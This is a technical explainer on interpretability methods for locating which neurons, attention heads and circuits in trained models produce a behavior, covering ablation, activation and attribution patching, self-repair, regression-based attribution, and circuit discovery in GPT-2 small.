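# Attributing a trained model's behavior to its neurons, attention heads and circuits

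## What does it mean for a component to be responsible for a behavior?

In AI interpretability research, component attribution means identifying which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behavior. The part might be a single neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. The behavior might be anything measurable at the output, such as a language model's preference for one name over another at the end of a sentence. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights without anyone assigning them roles, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part does, mostly by changing parts and observing the output.

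Components are only one place to look for the source of a behavior. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (2025) distinguishes attribution to components from attribution to input features and to training data, each of which has its own methods. A 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main annual machine learning conferences, brought several of these questions together. NeurIPS described the theme of the workshop, *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)*, as tying a model's behavior back to factors in the pipeline that made it, including training data, subcomponents inside the model, and learning algorithms. The example for subcomponents was whether anyone can identify the subnetwork of a language model that implements addition. NeurIPS's description of the second edition, in December 2024, still included that question.

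### The model as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. First come the attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones. Then comes an MLP block, a bank of thousands of neurons that works on each position separately. In the notation of Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, layer $i$ does this to the stream $x_i$:

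$$x'_i = x_i + \text{Attn}_i(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x'_i + \text{MLP}_i(x'_i)$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads and MLP blocks only add to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all their outputs, and any component can read what any earlier one wrote. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge wherever one component's output reaches another's input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that this situation is unusual and convenient for causal inference. Researchers know the whole causal graph with certainty and can set any variable to any value, although the variables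 have no obvious meaning.

Researchers still have to decide what counts as one component, a choice known as granularity. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature uses, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 3,072 neurons in each MLP block, or nearly 37,000 neurons in all. A researcher can split any of these further by token position. Large units combine several functions. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers and conceded that this was probably too coarse. Small units require more experiments, and each may have an effect too small to distinguish from noise. The usual advice is to start with large units and then move to smaller ones, a rule of thumb given by Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

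The behavior also needs a precise definition. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary". The behavior metric, the single number that stands for this behavior, is commonly the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit difference of 2.57, the value measured in one study of GPT-2 small on sentences of this kind, makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable as "John". A head that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference, so the metric isolates the choice between the names from the expectation that some name comes next. If the metric were the logit for "Mary" alone, that head would look important.

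### Responsibility as a counterfactual effect

Seeing that a component is active on the prompt does not settle much, because later components may ignore what it writes. Researchers therefore define responsibility by intervention. Let $M(x)$ be the behavior metric on input $x$, and let $c$ be a component. The effect of $c$ is the change in the metric when $c$ takes some other value $v$ while the rest of the model computes as usual:

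$$\text{effect of } c = M(x \mid c \leftarrow v) - M(x)$$

A large drop means that the behavior depended on $c$ having its original value rather than $v$. The formula does not specify $v$, and the result depends heavily on which value is chosen.

Ablation means overriding a component's output to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which is simple, but zero has no special status inside a network. Suppose a neuron's output stays between 4 and 6 on all ordinary text. Later layers have adapted to a constant of about 5, and zero ablation removes that constant along with any information carried by the variation. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a dataset, which keeps the constant and removes only the variation. But the average can be a value the component never takes. For example, a head that outputs +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half has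 a mean of 0. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the component's value from a run on another input.

All of these push the model off its normal range to some degree. A resampled value is ordinary in itself, but next to the rest of the original run it may form a combination that no input could produce. Training never shaped the model's response to such a state, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that the response can be erratic. Their clearest example involves the rescaling step at the end of the model, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Overriding a head tends to shorten the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything the other components wrote gets louder. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and the head itself contributed $d$ to the logit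 of the right token, then replacing the head's output with something irrelevant changes that logit by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda examined one head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where it contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in that model's last attention layer, zero ablation could even raise the correct token's logit, although the head had been increasing it.

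Ablation changes a component's output but leaves the model's other weights as they are, even though they were trained with the component in place. It therefore doesn't show what the model would be like if it had been trained without the component, since training would have produced different weights throughout the rest of the model.

### Activation patching

Resampling needs a second input, and a random passage is a poor choice for most purposes, since it differs from the prompt in topic, grammar and everything else. Activation patching uses a matched prompt instead, changed just enough that a different answer is right. Here the clean input could be the sentence about the apple, and the counterfactual input could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is "John". The procedure takes three passes through the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) lays it out:

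1. Run the model on the clean input, save the activations and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input and do the same, still subtracting "John" from "Mary", so that the number should now be negative.
3. Run it on one of the two inputs again, but overwrite the chosen component with its saved value from the other run, let the later layers compute from there, and record the logit difference once more.

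The third pass can go in either direction. Noising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, puts the counterfactual value into the clean run to test whether the component's clean value is necessary to maintain the behavior. Denoising restores the clean value in the counterfactual run to test whether that value is sufficient to bring the behavior back. If the clean run gives +3 and the counterfactual run gives −3, and restoring one head moves the counterfactual result to 0, the head recovers half of the gap. A full sweep repeats the third pass for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

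Patching only finds components that behave differently on the two prompts. A head that registers that a name should come next behaves the same on both, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model needs it. The choice of counterfactual input therefore determines which components the experiment can find. In the pair above, the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John" and also from the first name mentioned to the second. If the counterfactual is instead "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", the right answer is still the first name mentioned. Patching would therefore find a head that only carries the information "the answer is the first name" with the original pair, but not with this one.

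### Two heads, two answers

Noising and denoising are different tests, not the same test run in opposite directions, as a toy model shows. The model has two heads, each with the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input, and its output depends on them by one of the rules below.

| The output is | Clean run | Counterfactual run | Clean run, one head patched out | Counterfactual run, one head restored |
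|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either head is on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only if both heads are on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the average of the two heads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the "either" rule, patching out one head (noising) has no effect because the other is still on, so by that test neither head is responsible. Restoring one head in the counterfactual run (denoising) recovers the whole behavior, so by that test each head is fully responsible. Under the "both" rule the results swap, and patching out either head destroys the behavior while restoring either one has no effect. The two tests agree only when the heads' contributions add up. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) states the general result that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both tests for this reason.

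Noising and denoising can also give different results because components sit at different depths in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. With random words as the counterfactual input, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still missing, whereas the neuron's clean value already includes the effects of everything upstream. A researcher who ran only the denoising experiment might conclude that the neuron produces the behavior by itself.

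The claim "this head is responsible" has no single meaning until we specify which run was the baseline, which value replaced the head's own, and which metric measured the change.

### Self-repair in real models

Large language models contain something close to the "either" rule. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its activations with activations from 15 other prompts. For each layer, they compared two measures. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the change affect later layers.

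For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also break things downstream. Later layers were compensating. After attention layer 18 was ablated, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, and the general term is self-repair. Late MLP layers also compensated, by lowering the top answer's logit less than they did in the intact model. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The effect appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which had earlier been suggested as a possible cause because it switches off random units during training and so rewards redundancy.

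An ablation score alone cannot distinguish a later component that cancels part of a layer's effect from a backup that acts only when the layer is removed, though the two have different implications for responsibility. Suppose a layer adds 1 to the correct token's logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the layer removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3, which fairly measures the layer's net contribution in the intact model. Now suppose the layer adds 1, nothing cancels it, and a backup supplies 0.7 only when the layer is ablated. The logit again falls by 0.3, but the layer was contributing the full 1 in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the responsible component in this second case is the original layer or the parts that compensate for it.

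That study examined whole layers of one model on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda followed it up by studying single attention heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They found self-repair there too, but it was partial and very noisy. For the same head, it varied from token to token, and sometimes it overcompensated, so the model did better with the head ablated. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the rescaling step described above, but caution that this figure is only a rough indication. They are not very worried about the consequences for finding circuits, the small subgraphs that researchers propose as responsible for a behavior. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head usually still looks important after partial repair, though mistakes are likely with borderline heads.

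That reassurance looks weak in some cases. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads write the correct name to the output on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three reduces the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Ablating the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A fully dormant backup is harder to detect than the toy model's second head, which was active in the clean run. When we measure heads one at a time in the intact model, a dormant backup can look exactly like a head that does nothing.

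Their remedy is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers removed, and to rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. The method therefore requires the primary heads to be identified first.

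Later layers can cancel part of an earlier layer's output even when nothing is ablated. Patrawala and colleagues compared what neighboring layers write to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbors was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. In such models, a layer's direct effect is larger than its lasting contribution, and ablating the layer also removes part of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so ablation results from GPT-2 small may not apply directly to newer models.

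## How can thousands of components be scored without testing each one?

Activation patching requires a separate forward pass for every component on every prompt. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each position as a separate component.

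Researchers can avoid testing each component separately in two main ways. They can estimate every patching result at once from the model's gradients, or they can repeatedly ablate many components together and estimate each one's contribution statistically. The two methods measure different quantities, so their scores can disagree even when neither contains an error.

### Attribution patching

The gradient of the behavior metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, computes this rate for every activation in a single backward pass. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the run that we want to patch, let $a'$ be its value from the other run, and let $\delta = a' - a$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

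$$M(a+\delta) \approx M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

so the estimated effect of the patch is the gradient times the activation difference:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using this estimate for all components at once. Two forward passes supply $a$ and $a'$, one backward pass supplies the gradients, and the scores are then computed by multiplication. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for the GPT-2 XL example above. Syed, Rager and Conmy later applied the same idea to edges.

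The estimate replaces a curve with its tangent, so it works best when the patch is small. Nanda found that it worked decently for the outputs of single heads but badly for the whole residual stream. It can also give no credit to a component that the behavior depends on. Suppose the metric is $M(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with the activation and then levels off, and we patch from $a = 2$ to $a = 0$. The true effect is $M(0) - M(2) = -1$, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is $0 \times (-2) = 0$. Patching from 0 to 2 instead gives an estimate of 2, when the true effect is 1.

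Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient at $m$ points along the path from $a$ to $a'$:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{IG}} = \delta\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla M\!\left(a + \tfrac{i}{m}\delta\right)$$

In the example, the slope is 0 on half of the path and 1 on the other half, so the average is 1/2, and $1/2 \times (-2) = -1$, which is correct. But every point on the path needs another gradient computation, and measuring each component's effect separately requires a separate path for each one.

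Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then running real activation patching on the highest-scoring components. This second step catches any component that scored too high. False negatives are the more serious problem because a component that wrongly scored near zero never reaches the second step.

Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives and built a variant, AtP\*, to address both. One cause is saturation in attention. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, softmax is nearly flat, like $\min(a,1)$ at $a = 2$. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing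 this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A near-perfect cancellation is unlikely to occur in all of these passes. In tests on Pythia-12B, the attention fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. Cancellation varied from prompt to prompt, so the fix for cancellation helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts.

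*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in the backward pass with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural network predictions. The method treats some of the factors in each nonlinear step as constants, including the attention weights and the divisor in the rescaling step. For an activation function, the coefficient is the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. In the example above, that ratio is 1/2 at $a = 2$, which gives the correct answer of −1, though it is exact only because the patched value is zero. Relevance patching takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. On 100 prompt pairs of the Mary-and-John kind, its scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with real activation patching, compared with 0.006 for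 attribution patching. The improvements were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where ordinary attribution patching is weakest.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also uses no counterfactual prompt. It takes the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit and carries it backward through a linearized version of the model, scoring every component with one forward and one backward pass. Each score measures how much a component adds to the answer's logit, without the control that a logit difference provides.

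### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined what the Taylor expansion leaves out. The largest omitted term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. This term describes how the slope changes along the patch, and it includes every nonlinear step between the component and the output. An easier fix would use only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang compared the two in three model families. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

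They conclude that most of the error comes from the network's downstream response, and that earlier fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete because they act locally. The evidence for the second conclusion is indirect, since their error comparison leaves out AtP\* and RelP, which work at a different granularity. The criticism also seems to apply less to RelP, which changes the backward pass in every downstream layer.

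Their reliability score divides the omitted term by the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score near zero suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The score takes little compute, so it is useful as a warning despite the many false alarms.

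The correction adds the omitted term to the estimate. Differentiating the gradient once more gives this term without constructing $H$, and takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and correct each one. This can be necessary, as in the $\min(a,1)$ example, where the second derivative at $a = 2$ is also zero. A single correction therefore leaves the estimate at 0, whereas five steps give −0.8.

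The table shows their results for some of the hardest and easiest cases. Each figure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a later year | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
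| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, completing a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The headline 82% reduction in error comes from the first row. On the factual tasks, where attribution patching was least accurate, five steps removed only 6% to 8% of the error in these two models. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for one expansion to approximate. Integrated gradients also did poorly on the factual tasks. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, using ten points along the path left an error of 40.6%, compared with 40.7% for the five-step correction. For models with 8 billion or more parameters, Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would need about 25 GPU-days per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction.

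Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure the error instead of deriving it. They noticed that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method patches a small, representative sample of neurons exactly, takes the median error, and shifts the estimate for every neuron it doesn't patch by that amount. The remaining exact patches are used on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14% to 18%, with exact measurements for only 1% of the neurons. However, on Gemma both strategies found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction mainly improves the scores of lower-ranked neurons.

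Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was less reliable. It reduced the error in estimated average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Component models

All of these methods estimate what happens when one component changes and the others stay intact. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, instead try to predict the output after ablating any chosen set of components. Let $s_i$ be 1 if component $i$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. A component model is a simple function $g$ that takes the list of ones and zeros for a given input and predicts the behavior metric. Component attribution is the special case in which $g$ is linear, so that each component has one score $w_i$:

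$$g(s) = b + \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Their algorithm, COAR (component attribution via regression), estimates the scores as follows:

1. Pick a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the components, ablate it, and record the metric.
2. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
3. Fit $b$ and the weights $w_i$ by ordinary linear regression.

We can fit the regression by hand for the toy model whose output is 1 if either of two heads is on, because two heads have only four subsets. Each head gets a weight of 0.5, and the intercept is 0.25.

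| Heads left on | True output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| First only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

Ablating one head at a time gives both heads a score of zero, while the regression gives each a score of 0.5, which better reflects that they matter. But the regression predicts an output of 1.25 for the intact model, when the actual output is 1, because a linear function cannot represent redundancy. The weights also don't distinguish redundancy from other rules. They would still be 0.5 each if the output were 1 only when both heads are on, or if it were the average of the two, and only the intercept would differ.

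Shah and colleagues tested whether a linear model is good enough for a real network, mainly using a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Its components were 22,720 convolution filters, each responding to a small visual pattern anywhere in the image. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. They ablated 100,000 random subsets, each containing 5% of the filters, by setting the filters' weights to zero. They then used the fitted scores to predict the margin when new subsets of the same size were ablated. The correlation between predicted and true margins averaged 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating each filter alone.

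A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variance, so much of the network's response remains unexplained. The comparison also favors COAR because it fits its scores to the same kind of many-filter ablation that the test uses. Its 100,000 runs are more than the 22,720 needed to test every filter once. COAR still beat the alternatives with two to five times fewer samples, but that is roughly as many runs as testing each filter once. Here, COAR predicts joint ablations better than the alternatives but saves little or no computing time.

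Shah and colleagues also used the scores to edit models, which tests the scores more directly because the filters are removed. They compared each filter's scores on target images with its scores on reference images and ablated the filters that differed most. Removing eight filters from the ResNet-50 cut its accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. They also trained a smaller network on images in which half of the airplanes carried a blue square. Adding the square to test images then reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 filters, chosen using ten pairs of images with and without the square, raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on clean images by no more than 1%. The researchers had planted this backdoor and knew what the trigger looked like, so the result does not show that COAR can discover an unknown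 one.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, although Shah and colleagues also applied COAR to two small language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2. Kramár and colleagues had tried a similar estimate from random subsets on language models and found that attribution patching located the largest individual effects with less computation. They still used random subsets to put a statistical upper limit on the effects that AtP\* might have missed.

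Random ablation takes much less compute when only a few components matter. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used a regression that pushes most weights to zero, on Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. With 100 ablated versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they found five attention heads whose removal cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 48 percentage points and barely affected general language benchmarks. Testing all 1,024 heads one by one gave five heads with nearly the same effect. Results varied between random seeds, with an average drop of 41 points, and the two methods gave mostly different top fives. Two heads alone accounted for a drop of 35 points, so the other three places in the top five mattered much less. The model performed poorly when the task-specific heads were kept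 and most others were ablated, so the task-specific heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient.

### Interactions and learned rankings

Adding products of components to the linear model lets it describe redundancy. For the toy model with two interchangeable heads, $s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2$ is exactly right in all four cases. However, the number of possible products grows exponentially with the number of components. SPEX, a 2025 method, assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for those, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs. In its successor, *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that important interactions among many inputs usually come with important interactions among subsets of them. They fit an ensemble of small decision trees, which captures this nested structure well, and read the interactions off the trees. This took about a tenth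 as many model runs as SPEX.

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on history questions, taking three layers at a time. When they used it to decide which heads to remove, the reduced models answered more questions correctly than when they used a linear model. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a larger share of the fitted effects in deeper layers than in earlier ones. The method is less reliable when interactions lack the nested structure.

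Interactions may matter less for finding a few dominant heads. Bair and colleagues compared their linear method with ProxySPEX on GSM8K, and the two produced nearly the same drop in accuracy. The linear method used 300 runs over all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX used 500 runs over 96 heads. But Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 runs for a search of that size, so ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual number of runs.

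Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores directly. At each step, their algorithm picks a random number $k$, leaves roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components unchanged, and moves the rest toward their values on a counterfactual input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the kept components better preserve the behavior. Because $k$ changes at every step, training produces a single ranking in which each larger set contains the smaller ones.

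Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of such rankings, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark averages the logit difference over kept sets of many sizes, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the kept components often favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, partly because the component scores are trained to maximize the logit difference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large sets.

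### One part missing, or many

The random-subset scores depend on how many components are missing. Suppose each head in the toy model is missing with probability $p$. When either head is enough, a head matters only if the other is missing, so its regression weight is $p$. When both heads are needed, a head matters only if the other is present, so its weight is $1 - p$. The hand calculation above weighted all four subsets equally, which means $p = 0.5$ and both weights are 0.5. With 5% of components missing, as in the ResNet-50 test, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. Ablating one component at a time corresponds to the limit as $p$ goes to zero, where the weights are 0 and 1.

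Attribution patching and its corrections estimate this limiting case, with a counterfactual value in place of an ablation. This case is the relevant one for measuring how much one head matters in the model as it normally runs. COAR estimates a component's average effect when other components are also ablated, which is more useful for predicting the effect of removing many parts together. Neither approach reliably reveals backups. If each component has a 5% chance of being ablated, all three name movers in GPT-2 small will be ablated together in only about one random subset in 8,000, so their backup heads would still receive very little credit.

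## How are circuits found, and how is their faithfulness measured?

A list of components ranked by score shows which parts of a model matter for a behavior, but not how they work together. Two heads can both score highly because each writes the answer on its own, or because the first steers the attention of the second. Self-repair can also put the list in the wrong order. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that ordinary activation patching gives the backup name movers in GPT-2 small a score of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. When they averaged over experiments that hold some later components at their clean values, which stops those components from compensating, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

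A circuit contains more information than a ranking, because it is a subgraph that specifies the edges between components as well as the components themselves. Each component reads the sum of everything written before it, so a researcher can patch a single edge. If $a_u$ is the clean output of component $u$ and $a'_u$ its counterfactual output, patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes only what $v$ reads:

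$$x_v \leftarrow x_v + (a'_u - a_u)$$

Every component except $v$ still reads $a_u$. If the behavior metric drops, then $v$ was using $u$'s output. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small, made up of the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output logits. Each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value (the vector that determines what the head copies), which brings the number of edges to about 32,000.

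### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification, the task in the Mary-and-John sentences. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it by hand in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They worked backward from the output, first finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each step they patched a head's output along only selected connections, using sentences with three unrelated names as the counterfactual.

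Their circuit has 26 attention heads. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", information flows through it as follows:

1. Two previous-token heads act at "went", the word after the first "John", and record there that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Four induction heads detect the same repetition by another route, attending to "went" with the help of the record left there. Both groups write a signal that the name is a repeat, including where it first appeared.
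3. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final word, "to". They read this signal from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the name movers, which lowers the name movers' attention to "John".
4. Three name mover heads, also acting at "to", attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

One of the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads fit these descriptions only loosely. The circuit's other ten heads are two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and the eight backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by ablating all three name movers.

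They also tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on, by patching in signals from sentences with different names or a different name order. Let $S_{pos}$ be 1 if the signal about the position of the first "John" is correct and −1 if it is inverted. Let $S_{tok}$ be the same for the signal about the name itself, with 0 for an unrelated name. The logit difference was then approximately

$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

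The position signal matters more than the identity signal. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John".

Under this account, the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, so repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeated "Mary", and the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

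Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked the connections without patching. They held the attention weights and neuron activations fixed so that they could divide the credit for an output among earlier components, then traced that credit backward. S-inhibition heads were typically the largest contributors to the name movers' queries. The other two connections they checked, into the S-inhibition heads' values and the induction heads' keys, appeared in at least 95% of traces.

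The circuit leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. Wang and colleagues kept all of them active. When they instead ablated every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Automatic search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work for each behavior. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm they named ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

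1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, patch one incoming edge with its counterfactual value and measure the KL divergence, which describes how far the pruned graph's predictions are from the full model's.
4. If the divergence rises by less than $\tau$, leave the edge patched for good. Otherwise restore it.
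5. Continue until every edge has had its turn. The edges never removed are the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

ACDC leaves removed edges out while it tests the rest, so it can detect some redundancy that patching one component at a time misses. In the toy model where either of two heads is enough, ACDC removes the first because patching it has no effect, then keeps the second because patching it now destroys the behavior. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two heads, and the search order determines which. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed their results.

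The algorithm was also sensitive to other settings. It missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its metric, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers built to run a known program, it did poorly with counterfactual patching but recovered the exact circuit with zero ablation. It also needs a forward pass for every edge it tests.

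Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids that cost by applying the gradient estimate from the previous section to edges. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of an edge as

$$s(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\nabla_{x_v} M$$

With this order of subtraction, an edge that supports the behavior gets a positive score. The method stores one activation difference for each node and one gradient for each of the node's inputs, then scores each edge by multiplying two of these vectors. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges or adds edges greedily.

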